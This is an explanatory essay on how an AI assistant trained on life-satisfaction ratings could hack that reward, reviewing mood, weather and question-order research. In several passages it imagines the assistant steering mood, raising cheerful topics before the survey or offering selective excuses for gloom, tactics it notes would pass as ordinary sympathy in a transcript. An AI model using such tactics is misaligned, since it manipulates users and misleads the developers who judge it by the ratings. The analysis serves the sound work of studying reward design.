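# How an assistant trained on life-satisfaction ratings could manipulate mood and survey context

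## What are wellbeing ratings, and why train an assistant on them?

Wellbeing ratings are numbers that people give when asked how well their life is going or how they feel. Psychologists wrote most of the standard questions, and economists adopted them later. Governments now collect the answers routinely. Close to 90% of the member states of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ask about life satisfaction in national household surveys (OECD, 2025). A few AI researchers have proposed training AI assistants, meaning chatbots built on large language models, to raise these ratings, in the hope that the assistants will improve people's lives as well as please them.

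A person's answer to a wellbeing question depends on more than how their life is going. It can also be affected by their mood, the previous question, a memory that has just come up, or the person they happen to compare themselves with. An assistant that talks with someone every day has some influence over all of these. If training rewards it for high ratings, it might learn to change the conditions under which people answer without improving their lives.

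### The main questions and their scales

Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how well their life is going. Surveys usually measure it with a single question. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", answered on a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). The OECD tells interviewers that the answer should be a considered judgement rather than a report of the respondent's current emotional state, but respondents may still mix the two.

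The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Diener, Emmons, Larsen and Griffin published in 1985, measures the same judgement with five statements. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. One is "In most ways my life is close to my ideal", and another says that they would change almost nothing if they could live their life over. Totals run from 5 to 35. In the University of Connecticut's copy of the form, *Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2024), 20 is neutral and 31 or more is "extremely satisfied".

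The Cantril ladder, named after the social researcher Hadley Cantril, asks people to imagine a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 is the worst, and to say which step they stand on now. The polling company Gallup uses it in more than 150 countries and also asks which step people expect to be on in five years. Gallup counts someone as "thriving" if they answer at least 7 for the present and at least 8 for the future. The image of a ladder may affect the answers. Lund University reports that in an experiment with 1,500 UK adults, the wording often made people think of wealth and power.

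All of these are evaluative measures, because respondents judge their life as a whole. Experienced measures cover only feelings during a moment or a day. The quickest kind records momentary affect, which is how good or bad, and how calm or excited, a person feels right now. In *Perceived financial well-being and its association with frontostriatal functional connectivity*, researchers texted participants at five random times a day for a week and had them rate from 0 to 10 how good or bad, how interested or bored, and how active or passive they felt at that moment.

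Prompting people throughout the day is hard in a large survey, so the day reconstruction method relies on their memory of a single day instead. *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being* (Kahneman and Krueger, 2006) describes the procedure. Respondents first write a diary of the previous day, divided into episodes, noting when each began and ended, what they were doing, where and with whom. Then they rate nine feelings for each episode, such as happy, worried and angry, from 0 ("Not at all") to 6 ("Very Much"). An early study used this method with 909 working women in Texas. Researchers can use these records to calculate how much of the day someone spent in an unpleasant state, which they can't learn from a life-satisfaction score.

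### How a rating becomes a reward

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text and choosing among the likely ones. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The model produces a reply or a whole conversation, the developer scores it with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. Over many conversations, the average reward goes up.

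The most familiar form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare candidate replies and pick the one they prefer. A second model typically learns to predict their picks and then supplies the reward.

A developer could use life satisfaction instead by asking users the 0 to 10 question some time after they had talked with the assistant, and treating each answer as the reward for the conversations before it. The algorithm receives only a transcript and a number. If users who heard a certain sort of remark gave higher answers, the assistant will make that sort of remark more often, whether it helped them find a job or only cheered them up before the question arrived.

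### The case for training on wellbeing

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept that training on immediate approval is reasonable when the task is code or a summary, since a person can judge the result at once. They object to it for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the reply someone wants to hear often differs from the one that would serve them. They imagine a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a good answer once. But after weeks of such replies, the user has put off looking honestly at the situation, and ratings of the individual replies don't measure that harm.

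Anderson and colleagues therefore want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. Providers would ask users days or weeks later how things turned out, at first only to evaluate models and then, where the measures prove valid, to train them. Anderson and colleagues suggest the Satisfaction With Life Scale as one of the instruments for the evaluations. They would keep helpfulness, truthfulness and the user's agency as separate targets rather than maximise a single number, and would set explicit limits on manipulation.

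One practical obstacle is that a single rating has to be used to score hundreds of messages, most of which had nothing to do with it. Anderson and colleagues suggest training a model to predict a conversation's outcome from its first part, and using the predictions as interim rewards. That would make training easier, but any fault in the outcome measure would carry over to the predictions. If good moods raise the final rating, for example, the model will also reward good moods during the conversation.

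They also respond to the objection that follow-up surveys would be noisy, biased and bad for privacy. They argue that the alternative is worse, because developers already optimise for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. This seems a good reply about noise, which mostly slows learning down, but bias is a harder problem. Survey researchers can often allow for a bias they know about, whereas training will push a model towards whatever the bias favours.

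Others had already made the broader case. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* observes that what societies measure guides what they do, and that measuring clicks produced platforms very good at getting clicks. The essay calls for measuring how AI affects wellbeing and training models to support it, but cautions that a measure of wellbeing is not wellbeing itself. In *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, the blogger amandango proposed that people rate their wellbeing after each conversation with an AI product, so that a public table could rank the products. Amandango concedes that data over many years would be ideal, but chooses short-term ratings because they are easier to collect. However, a rating given during a conversation or just after it is also the one an assistant is best placed to influence.

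### What developers have used so far

No developer appears to have said publicly that it trained an assistant on life-satisfaction scores. The signals companies have described are mostly forms of approval. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the rewards for a ChatGPT update, then withdrew the update because the model flattered people. Meta has trained a model to earn heart reactions. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) counts it as a sign of success when users leave having done what they came for, and when they come back.

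Two cases come closer. Slingshot AI, which makes the therapy chatbot Ash, uses reinforcement learning on "immediate and longer-term signals" from users' conversations, according to a press release that Fitt Insider carried. These signals could reflect how someone is doing, but they are not survey answers about the person's life. The other case is Sora, OpenAI's video app. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that most users, looking back over six months, should feel their life was better for using Sora, and that OpenAI would change or close the app if they did not. He also mentioned periodic checks on users' mood and wellbeing. This was a product goal, and there is no sign that the answers trained a model. The blogger Reece (2026) noted that the app closed about six months later.

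We can't observe this problem directly in any deployed system, so we have to judge how serious it would be from survey experiments and from assistants trained on other signals.

### Separating the life from the conditions of asking

A simple model keeps the parts of the problem distinct:

rating = L + C + e

L is how the person would judge their life on a typical day, with no particular question or conversation just before. C is how much the circumstances of being asked raise or lower that judgment, through mood, earlier questions, recent memories or a choice of comparison. The noise, e, is random variation, such as wavering between a 7 and an 8.

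We can expect a C because most people don't have a life-satisfaction score already in mind. Kahneman and Krueger say that in most cases people construct the answer only when asked, partly from their current mood, their memory and the immediate context.

The sum is a simplification. Someone whose L is 9 can give a rating at most one point higher, whatever the conditions. A new comparison may also start as part of C and become part of L once it shapes how the person judges their life on any day. L is also only a judgement, and it can be wrong about how well a life is going.

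Over many users, e cancels out because it is above zero about as often as below. Much of C also cancels out in an ordinary survey. Kahneman and Krueger expect the effects of recent, irrelevant events to average out in a representative sample, because some people have had a good morning and others a bad one. But C doesn't cancel out in training if a single assistant talks to all the respondents and gets more reward by raising every C. The average reward is then average L plus average C, so a gain of a tenth of a point in either one increases the reward equally.

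Reward hacking means raising a reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. Here, that is raising C without raising L.

Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, are both on rung 5 of the Cantril ladder, close to the worldwide mean of 5.35 in the World Database of Happiness' *Study Helliwell et al. (2016)*. Ana's assistant spends three months helping her contest a debt and find work with better hours, and her L rises to 6. She takes the survey on an ordinary Tuesday, when C is 0, and answers 6. Ben's assistant gives him no such help, but shortly before the survey it gets him talking about a holiday he loved and then about how much better off he is than he was at twenty. His L is still 5 and C is +1, so he also answers 6.

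When e is zero in both cases, the two assistants earn the same reward, and training strengthens both kinds of behaviour equally. A stranger who asked the same question a week later, without such a chat first, would get a 6 from Ana and a 5 from Ben.

A chat about holidays probably raises ratings by less than a whole rung, which is nearly half the worldwide standard deviation of 2.24 in the same database. But a hack can have a smaller effect than the best real help and still raise the average more, because it may work on more people. Suppose help like Ana's succeeds with one user in five and adds a rung each time, for an average gain of 0.2. If a cheerful chat adds 0.3 for nearly everyone, training will favour the chat. If an assistant did both, its developer would see average life satisfaction rise by about 0.5, but three fifths of that rise would not reflect any improvement in users' lives.

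### A pleasant evening

Now suppose that Ben's assistant was not steering him towards anything. They talked about films until late, he laughed a lot, and when the survey happened to arrive he gave his life a 6 instead of his usual 5. He seems to have got something out of the evening. On one view, which Kahneman and Krueger trace to the economist Francis Edgeworth, happiness over a period is the sum of its moments, so the evening made Ben's week better. A momentary rating or a day reconstruction should record that improvement.

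But the ladder is meant to measure something else, and the extra rung is still part of C. By Thursday, Ben would answer 5 again. The National Academies' *Additional Conceptual and Measurement Issues* contrasts such feelings with evaluations of life, pointing out that the feelings mostly reflect whatever has people's attention at the time, and past events much less. A developer who reads the 6 as an improvement in Ben's life has mistaken a few good hours for a lasting change.

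People's memory of an experience is an unreliable guide to how good it was. In an experiment that Kahneman and Krueger recount, people held a hand in water at 14°C for a minute, and by the end they rated the pain at 8.4 on a scale to 14. Over the next 30 seconds, the water warmed by one degree and the ratings fell to about 6.5. When people in studies like this look back, they give great weight to the worst moment and the end, and hardly any to how long the experience lasted. An assistant that ended every conversation pleasantly could therefore improve users' memories of their conversations without making the conversations much better.

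Many pleasant evenings could raise Ben's L. Kahneman and Krueger cite Diener's conclusion that people judge their lives partly by the rough balance of good and bad feelings in them, and partly by how their lives measure up to their goals. If Ben had been lonely and now had company he enjoyed most nights, his L could rise, and his answer on an ordinary day would show it. L might also stay the same because, as Anderson and colleagues point out, people get used to pleasures, and someone can enjoy an evening of snacks and scrolling while knowing that it does them no good. It makes sense to credit the assistant for Ben's evening on an experienced measure, and to wait for an ordinary day before crediting it with any change in his life.

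## How far does a person's mood change the answer?

Mood probably does change the answer, but by much less than the whole rung that a pleasant evening added to Ben's answer in the last example. In a famous 1983 experiment, students who answered on a sunny day rated their lives 1.7 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than students who answered on a rainy one. Later studies with samples more than a thousand times larger found the same effect to be tiny or absent.

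### Why mood might matter

To answer the life-satisfaction question properly, people would have to compare their health, work, family and money with some standard, decide how much each matters, and combine the results into one number. Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, argue that people usually treat how they feel at that moment as a fair summary of how their life is going. They stop relying on the feeling only if something makes them doubt that it has to do with their life, for example if they realise that they are gloomy because it is raining. They then compare their life with other people's or with their own past.

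This account, which psychologists call mood-as-information, fits what people say about their own answers. When Ross, Eyman and Kishchuk asked several groups of Canadian adults how they had arrived at a wellbeing rating, 41 to 53% of the reasons they gave concerned their current feelings, and only 5 to 13% were comparisons with other people.

A rival explanation is that a good mood brings good memories to mind, so people judge their lives mostly on the good parts. Cheerful people would give higher ratings under either explanation, but the two differ on what should happen when someone learns where their mood came from. If I realise that the rain has made me gloomy, my gloom is no longer evidence about my life. But any sad memories it brought up are still true and should still count. So if a remark about the rain is enough to bring gloomy people's ratings back up, they must have been using the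 feeling itself as evidence.

Mood should also matter less for narrower questions. You can judge your satisfaction with your income more easily than your satisfaction with your life, because you can compare your income figure with others. Schwarz and Strack describe a study in which the results of the German football team's 1982 championship matches changed people's satisfaction with life but not with their work or income. In another study, students answered either in a friendly office or in a laboratory that was small, dirty, hot, noisy and smelly. The students in the laboratory were less satisfied with their lives but more satisfied with their housing, presumably because their own rooms seemed better by comparison.

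### The experiments of 1983

Schwarz and Clore (1983) tested the idea in two experiments in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, the first with 61 undergraduates. Twenty years later, they explained in *Mood as Information* that they had needed something participants could plausibly blame for either a good or a bad mood. They chose a small, dark, soundproofed room that an earlier researcher had built for experiments on monkeys.

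The experimenters told participants that the study was about memory for sounds. They played short piano phrases and announced a 25-minute wait before the memory test. To fill the time, participants wrote a detailed description of a happy or sad event in their lives, which put them in a matching mood, and then answered some "preliminary general questions" about their life as a whole. Before all this, the experimenters had told some participants that earlier students had felt depressed and tense in the room, told others that earlier students had felt elated, and told a control group nothing about the room's effects.

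Participants who had described a happy event reported more satisfaction with life than those who had described a sad one. The difference disappeared when the sad group could blame the room for how they felt. They had still just spent a long time writing about something sad, so this result counts against the explanation that sad memories lowered their ratings.

In the weather experiment, an interviewer telephoned 84 people from the student directory, either on the first two sunny days of spring or several days into a new spell of rain. When the interviewer didn't mention the weather, average life satisfaction was 6.57 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy days. In other calls, the interviewer pretended to be calling from out of town and asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" After that question, people on rainy days were as satisfied with their lives as people on sunny days. The question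 stopped people from letting a low mood lower their rating of their lives, but a mood rating at the end of the call showed that it hadn't cheered them up.

In both experiments, an outside explanation for people's moods affected only those in a bad mood. Schwarz and Clore had half expected this, since people are more likely to look for the cause of a bad mood than of a good one.

Other small experiments seemed to confirm that trivial events could change people's view of their lives. In one, Schwarz found that people who had just picked up a dime from a photocopier reported more satisfaction with life.

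### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

Each of the 1983 experiments had six combinations of mood and explanation, with about ten people per group in the first experiment and 14 in the second. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, reports that groups this small were typical, with an average of 11 people per group in studies of mood and life satisfaction. With groups this small, only a very large difference will pass a significance test. If journals mostly publish the studies that pass, the published effects will be too large on average, even if every experimenter was careful.

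The published effects were large. Lucas puts them at between 1 and 2.5 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average). He points out that effects this large are hard to reconcile with the theory, which holds that the procedure changes mood and mood then changes the judgement. The effect on the judgement should therefore be smaller than the effect on mood. If a sad task lowers mood by one standard deviation, and each standard deviation of mood shifts life satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations, the task should lower life satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations. But the reported effects on life satisfaction were at least as large as the effects that such tasks usually have on mood itself.

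Simonsohn (2015) makes the same point in *Rain & Happiness*. The weather gap in 1983 was 1.7 points, which is larger than the gap between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed in it, about 1.5 points on the same scale.

### Weather in large surveys

Lucas and Lawless used a survey of almost a million Americans to test whether the weather on the day of the interview changed life satisfaction. Lucas reports that they found no evidence of a systematic effect, although with that many people they could have detected a very small one.

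Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2012), in *Subjective Well-Being*, did find an effect of weather on life satisfaction. They used an Australian survey that interviews the same people every year, so they could compare each person's answers in different weather. They matched the start time of each interview to readings from a weather station, usually within 20 kilometres. When sunshine was one standard deviation above average, life satisfaction was 0.012 points higher on the 0 to 10 scale. The effect of wind was about twice as large, at least among women. The combined difference between the best and worst values of sunshine, air pressure and wind anywhere in their data was 0.32 points, less than a fifth of the gap in 1983. Simonsohn calls the result basically zero, while Feddersen and colleagues call it significant. Both descriptions are fair, because with about 90,000 observations even a very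 small effect can be statistically significant.

Their other results support the theory better. Weather had almost no effect on answers to nine narrower questions, about things like people's jobs, finances, health and free time. Its effect on life satisfaction also shrank as people gained experience with the survey. Both patterns make sense if people rely on their mood when a question is hard, and if practice makes the question easier.

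Newer results are broadly similar. Dolan (2025), in *can sunshine make you happier*, reports on a very large Chinese study in which people were slightly but reliably more satisfied with their lives on sunnier days.

A defender of the original experiment could argue that these surveys were a poor copy of it, and Simonsohn goes through the main differences. Schwarz and Clore chose days when the weather was likely to matter, whereas the surveys ran in all weathers, but Lucas and Lawless found no larger effects on days when the weather was unusual for the season or unlike the days just before. The Australians had answered many other questions first and might already have attributed their mood to one of those. However, the students in 1983 had also been awake for hours before the phone call and could have attributed their mood to many other things. The Australian answers were also no noisier,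 varying slightly less than the students' did.

Schwarz gave a different reply in a 2013 email to Simonsohn. He said the experiment was about how people explain their moods, rather than about weather or life satisfaction, and that the supposed replications didn't even measure mood. This is a good defence of the theory, because if the weather doesn't change someone's mood, their answer on a rainy day can't show whether they would have used a bad mood as information. The weather seems to have little effect on mood. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, cites a study of 10 million Facebook users in which rain reduced positive posts and increased negative ones by about 1% each. Posts are only a rough guide to how people feel, but Yarkoni knew of no large study that had found a much bigger effect.

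It is a much weaker defence of the 1983 result. If rain hardly affects mood, it can't have lowered life satisfaction by 1.7 points through mood. Simonsohn's conclusion, which rejects the weather effect but not the theory behind it, is about right.

### Experiments that changed mood directly

A better test is to put people in a good or bad mood on purpose and then ask about their lives. Yap and colleagues (2017), including Lucas, repeated nine earlier experiments of this kind, using samples of 118 to 401 people, five to ten times as large as the originals. Most of the differences were not significant. Lucas puts the combined effect at about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the average effect in the original studies.

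The nine results are roughly what we should expect if mood has a small effect, even though a row of non-significant results looks bad for the theory. If 400 people are split evenly between a good and a bad mood, and the true effect is 0.15, a standard test will detect it only about one time in three. Detecting it reliably would take about 700 people in each group. The combined estimate is therefore a better guide than the number of non-significant results. However, it measures how these procedures affect ratings. If some of them barely changed people's moods, a real change of mood would have a larger effect than 0.15.

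In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, Askim and Knardahl (2021) put 67 Norwegian employees through a positive, a neutral and a negative phase in a laboratory. The order was random, and memory tasks between phases were meant to clear the previous mood. Film music played and pictures appeared on the screen while people answered questions, so the mood had little time to fade. The researchers checked that the procedure worked and found that most participants' moods changed. Yet only four of 20 questions were "somewhat influenced": those about having too much work, support from co-workers, satisfaction with getting to develop personally, and one item on agreeableness.

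This is good evidence that a change of mood doesn't affect everything a person reports. It is weaker evidence about life satisfaction, because Askim and Knardahl asked about work, health and personality. Schwarz and Strack would expect mood to matter little for narrower questions like these.

Studies that follow people through ordinary life have produced conflicting results. Eid and Diener measured mood and life satisfaction several times over three months. Lucas reports that mood varied a great deal while life satisfaction did not, and that short-lived changes in satisfaction were only weakly linked to changes in mood. By contrast, *Affect and satisfaction time dependency*, a study that repeatedly asked people how they felt and how satisfied they were at that moment, found considerable overlap between the two. Perhaps people treat a question about satisfaction right now as partly a question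 about their feelings. The researchers also allow that some people may tend to give similar answers to both questions, or that a third factor may drive both.

The blog Replication Index is more critical than Lucas. Its *Critical Review* of Schwarz and Strack's chapter accuses them of citing favourable studies selectively and calls their evidence weak and biased. Results like the dime on the photocopier, which suggest that people don't know their own minds, do deserve little weight now. But the idea that people sometimes use their mood to answer a hard question has held up better than the numbers have. Lucas thinks this probably happens, and doubts only that it distorts the ratings much.

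### How much a small effect is worth

A mood effect of 0.15 standard deviations matters little in a national survey, because good and bad moods mostly cancel out. Schwarz and Strack make an exception for events such as a big international football match, which can put much of a country in the same mood for a few days. An assistant with many users could do the same at any time by shifting their moods in the same direction.

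In the Australian survey the standard deviation was about 1.5 points, so a mood effect of 0.15 standard deviations is a little under a quarter of a point. Feddersen and colleagues estimate that having a job rather than being unemployed raises the same person's rating by 0.20 points. So on the day of the survey, being in a good rather than a bad mood may change the answer about as much as having a job does. A single day's rating doesn't show that the job matters far more to the person and has lasting benefits.

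An assistant probably couldn't raise each user's rating by the full quarter of a point, because the experiments mostly compared good moods with bad ones and most users will start somewhere in between. But even a gain of 0.1 would be larger than the gain from finding work for one in five unemployed users, which would raise the average rating of unemployed users by only 0.04. The cheerful chat imagined earlier, which added 0.3 for nearly everyone, would have to work better than the average laboratory procedure, but training would favour it even if its effect were much smaller.

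### From the weather to a conversation

The weather studies are weak evidence on whether an assistant could do this. Rain falls on everyone in a town, whatever affects each person's mood, and it may have started hours before the interviewer calls. An assistant could learn that one user brightens when talking about her garden and another when he wins an argument about football, and it could bring up that subject minutes before the user is asked the question. None of the experiments above tested influence tailored to one person in this way.

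An assistant could also influence how users explain their moods. In a 1983 study, a passing question about the weather raised rainy-day ratings to the sunny-day level. Suppose an assistant learned to tell gloomy users that the heat is getting everyone down this week, but said nothing of the kind to cheerful ones. Gloomy users would stop rating their lives lower because of their mood, while cheerful users would still rate theirs higher. Each remark might make that user's answer more accurate, but the errors would no longer cancel out, so the average rating would rise without any change in people's moods or lives. This depends on a finding from two small experiments, so it might not work. But it would be easy to try and hard to spot in a transcript, because it looks like ordinary sympathy.

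There are also good reasons to think that a cheering conversation would not raise the rating. Yap and colleagues used procedures designed to change mood shortly before the question, which are closer to a conversation than the weather is, and these had little effect. A user who has just been laughing with a chatbot also has an obvious outside cause for feeling good, and might discount the feeling when giving a rating. Schwarz and Clore point out that people are less likely to misread an emotion that is plainly about something, such as anger at a particular person, than a vague mood with no clear source. Delight at a particular joke might therefore add nothing to the rating, while a general sense of ease after a long chat might add a little. However, people in the 1983 experiments corrected for an outside cause only when they felt bad, so users may not think to question a good mood.

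A pleasant experience can also make other things look worse. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of how moods affect judgements, describes an experiment in which people enjoyed funny film clips more after an unpleasant film than after a pleasant one. If an assistant were much better company than a user's friends, the user might think less of those friends, and perhaps of their own life.

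## Do earlier questions and recalled events change the answer?

Earlier questions and recalled events can change the answer, sometimes by more than mood does. In early 2009, hearing a few questions about politics first lowered Americans' answers on the Cantril ladder by about 0.6 of a rung. But researchers who repeated one of the best-known experiments on this subject with more than 7,000 people could not reproduce its result. The effect depends on the topic and on what the respondent thinks about it.

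When the conditions of asking change a person's answer but the life being judged stays the same, survey researchers call the change a context effect, the C in the earlier sum. A question-order effect is a context effect caused by the preceding questions.

### How a topic can raise or lower a rating

Few people review their whole life to answer a survey question. Schwarz and Strack argue that people stop searching their memory once they feel reasonably sure of an answer. Some things, such as a divorce in progress, come to mind almost every time because they matter so much to the person. Others come to mind only because something has just brought them up.

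If people count the topic as part of their present life, the rating moves towards it, so a good event raises the rating and a bad one lowers it. Psychologists call this assimilation. If people don't count it that way, they may compare their life with it instead, and the rating moves away from it. Life can seem dull next to a wonderful summer long ago, or comfortable next to an old illness. Schwarz and Strack expect this effect, called contrast, when an event belongs to a different period of life or seems too unusual to represent the person's life in general.

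People also leave topics out of their answers on purpose. In conversation we try not to repeat what the other person already knows, so someone who has just told an interviewer about their marriage may take a question about life in general to mean their life apart from the marriage.

### Recalled events

Strack, Schwarz and Gschneidinger ran three experiments on West German students, published in 1985 as *Happiness and reminiscing*. The students wrote about good or bad events in their lives and then rated their happiness and life satisfaction. In the first experiment, 51 students at a school for translators listed three events, either recent or from at least five years before. In the second, 36 students wrote only about past events. Some described three events in a few sentences each, while others relived one event as vividly as they could and described it in up to two pages. In the third,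 64 students wrote about one past event and either described how it had happened or gave three explanations of why it had happened.

These are the average happiness ratings on a 0 to 10 scale, from the World Database of Happiness' *Study Strack et al. (1985)* and its companion entries:

| What students wrote about | After good events | After bad events | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three recent events, briefly | 7.9 | 6.1 | +1.8 |
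| Three events from at least five years before, briefly | 6.5 | 7.5 | −1.0 |
| Three past events, a few sentences each | 5.8 | 7.4 | −1.6 |
| One past event, relived vividly | 8.1 | 6.9 | +1.2 |
| One past event, how it happened | 7.2 | 5.3 | +1.9 |
| One past event, why it happened | 6.8 | 7.9 | −1.1 |

Students who recalled good recent events rated their lives higher than students who recalled bad ones. The effect reversed when students only listed or explained old events, with those who recalled bad events rating their present lives higher. When students relived an old event or described how it had unfolded, those who recalled good events again gave higher ratings.

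Mood seems to explain the difference. According to the World Database of Happiness, it accounted for most of the effect of vivid recall but not for the effect of brief recall. Writing a short list of old events probably barely changes people's mood, so they only compare the present with those events. Writing two pages about one of them can bring the old feelings back, and people may then treat those feelings as a sign of how life is going now.

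These experiments had only about 9 to 16 students per group, and the differences of −1.0 and −1.1 were not statistically significant. The averages are probably exaggerated, as in the mood experiments of the same period. A later study of recall by Eiser and de Mey also found that vividness mattered, but *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* (Robinson and Klein, 2018) describes the study's results as complex and apparently unexpected. The directions of the effects in the table are plausible, but their sizes are not a good guide to how large the effects would be in other people.

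The way people divide up their past may matter as much as how long ago something happened. In unpublished work that Schwarz and Strack describe, Schwarz and Hippler asked first-year students to report a good or bad event from two years earlier. On a scale from 1 to 11, the students' ratings averaged 8.7 after a good event and 7.4 after a bad one. For other students, the researchers added "that is, before you came to the university", and the averages were 6.2 after a good event and 8.2 after a bad one. The extra words placed the event in a finished part of the student's life. Strack, Schwarz and Nebel got a similar reversal with imagined future events when they reminded students that they would have left the university by then.

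An assistant could do any of this in ordinary conversation, and someone reading the transcript would see only friendly interest. It could ask a user about last weekend's good news, or remark on how hard their old job was. If the user mentioned a happy day from years ago, it could ask what the day was like and avoid phrases such as "back when you were still married".

### Questions about dating, marriage and health

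Even a single survey question might be enough to bring a topic to mind. In *Priming and communication* (1988), Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked 360 undergraduates how often they went on dates and how satisfied they were with their lives as a whole. They measured the correlation between the two answers, which is 0 when the answers are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation was −0.12 when the life question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first.

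Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, did the same with marriage. The correlation between satisfaction with marriage and with life was 0.32 when the life question came first and 0.67 when the marriage question came first. It was 0.46 when people answered questions about their job and leisure time as well as their marriage before the life question, presumably because marriage was then only one of several topics on their minds.

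They also tested whether people leave what they have just said about their marriage out of their life rating. The correlation was only 0.18 when they introduced the marriage and life questions together, as two questions about wellbeing, and 0.20 when they explicitly asked people to set their marriage aside. People who heard the joint introduction seem to have set their marriage aside without being told to.

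A higher correlation doesn't mean a higher average. Suppose that a rating is a weighted average of someone's satisfaction with the topic just raised, T, and with the rest of their life, R:

rating = wT + (1 − w)R

Bringing up the topic increases its weight, w. If R is 5 and w goes from 0.1 to 0.2, the rating of someone whose T is 8 rises from 5.3 to 5.6, while the rating of someone whose T is 2 falls from 4.7 to 4.4. The correlation between T and the rating goes up, but if there are equal numbers of both kinds of people, the average stays the same. A polling company that asks everyone the same question might therefore see no change in the average. An assistant that brought up the topic only with people who were happy about it would raise each of their ratings by 0.3 points.

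A question about someone's marriage probably doesn't have much effect on w, though. Robinson and Klein list earlier studies of marital and general happiness that variously found assimilation, contrast or no effect. In 2005, Schimmack and Oishi combined 16 studies of question order in a meta-analysis and ran several replications of their own. Robinson and Klein report that the earlier results varied widely and that several direct replications found no significant effect. Schimmack and Oishi concluded that the effects are typically small.

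Schimmack later reanalysed the same studies in Replication Index's *Thinking Too Fast About Life-Satisfaction Judgments* and reached a harsher conclusion. Smaller studies had reported larger effects, as we should expect if small studies with weak results often went unpublished. Correcting for this brought the estimated effect close to zero. Schimmack is a party to this dispute, and the correction can't settle it alone, because if some studies found real assimilation and others real contrast, their average could be close to zero even though order mattered in both groups.

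The largest replication supports Schimmack on marriage. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) asked 7,460 people about their relationship and their life as a whole. The correlation was 0.38 when the relationship question came first and 0.44 when it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction to the original study's. Most participants had already done other tasks, which could have weakened the effect, but among the 470 who did this task first, the correlation was 0.41 in either order.

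This result can fit the theory. Schimmack and Oishi point out that a question can't add a topic people would have thought of anyway, and many people probably think of their partner when they judge their life. In a study that Robinson and Klein describe, people who had just rated their lives most often said they had thought about family, friends and romance. If this explanation is right, questions about less obvious subjects would have more effect.

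Health doesn't fit this explanation well. In *Question order sensitivity of subjective well-being measures*, Lee, McClain and colleagues (2016) found that health and life satisfaction correlated at 0.31 when life satisfaction came first, 0.51 when the two questions were far apart, and 0.64 when health came first. The differences were larger among people with chronic conditions, who we might expect to think about their health anyway. However, the order may also have changed how people rated their health, so we can't tell from the correlations how much the life ratings moved.

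### The Gallup experiment

The strongest evidence that earlier questions can change average ratings comes from a Gallup survey tracking Americans' health and wellbeing. From January 2008, Gallup telephoned 1,000 randomly chosen adults a day. Because it was an election year, Gallup put political questions at the start, immediately before the ladder.

*The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (Deaton, 2011) describes a jump in the average on 6 April 2009, caused by a question Gallup had added to its survey. The jump was larger than any other change during the financial crisis. Deaton calculates that a real improvement of that size would have required income per person to more than double. The main events of the day, which included an earthquake in Italy and a country music award, do not explain the jump.

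Gallup already suspected that the political questions were lowering people's ratings. On 6 January 2009 it began leaving them out for a randomly chosen half of respondents, who heard the ladder question first. The other half were still asked political questions, which for most of the period were whether they approved of President Obama and whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the US. Over the next three months, people who heard the political questions placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower on average. Because respondents were assigned randomly and each half had around 500 people a day, neither chance nor differences between the groups can plausibly explain the gap.

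Deaton notes that the average ladder rating had fallen by about the same amount over the whole of 2008, and that three quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs to lower it as much. This implies that unemployment lowers a person's rating by about 0.8 of a rung, four times the Australian estimate in the last section. But Gallup interviewed different people each day, so Deaton had to compare unemployed people with other people, whereas the Australian researchers compared the same people in and out of work.

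In April, Gallup began asking people whether they were satisfied with their personal lives, in between the political questions and the ladder. This is a transition question, placed before a wellbeing item to turn respondents' attention back to their own lives. The gap between the two halves shrank from 0.6 to less than 0.1 of a rung. The gap disappeared in August, when Gallup reduced the political questions from two to one.

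The transition question may have taken people's minds off politics, or it may have reminded them of something pleasant and raised their ratings enough to offset the effect of the political questions. Gallup asked it only of people who had heard political questions, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. If the question raises ratings by itself, an assistant might get a higher score just by asking about someone's private life before the survey.

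Some respondents may also have been judging the country instead of their own lives. Husser and Fernandez (2015), in *We Are Happier than We Realize*, studied the common survey question "how would you say things are these days", which offers three levels of happiness. In telephone surveys in North Carolina, they added "in your life" for a random half of respondents. This raised the average by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 2, more than the gap of 0.27 between people in households earning over $75,000 and under $25,000. When asked to explain their answers, respondents who had heard the usual wording were much more likely to mention the state of society. The ladder question refers to the best and worst life "for you", so it should be harder to misread in this way, but a respondent who has just judged the president may still be thinking about the country.

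The political questions continued to affect answers later in the interview. About 16 questions after the ladder, most of them about health, Gallup asked whether people were satisfied with their standard of living. Those who had heard the political questions were still 3.6 percentage points less likely to say yes, although reports of the previous day's feelings had changed little or not at all. Deaton cites an experiment by Bishop in which an order effect persisted after as many as 101 intervening questions. A few minutes of other conversation may therefore not be enough to stop an earlier topic from affecting answers.

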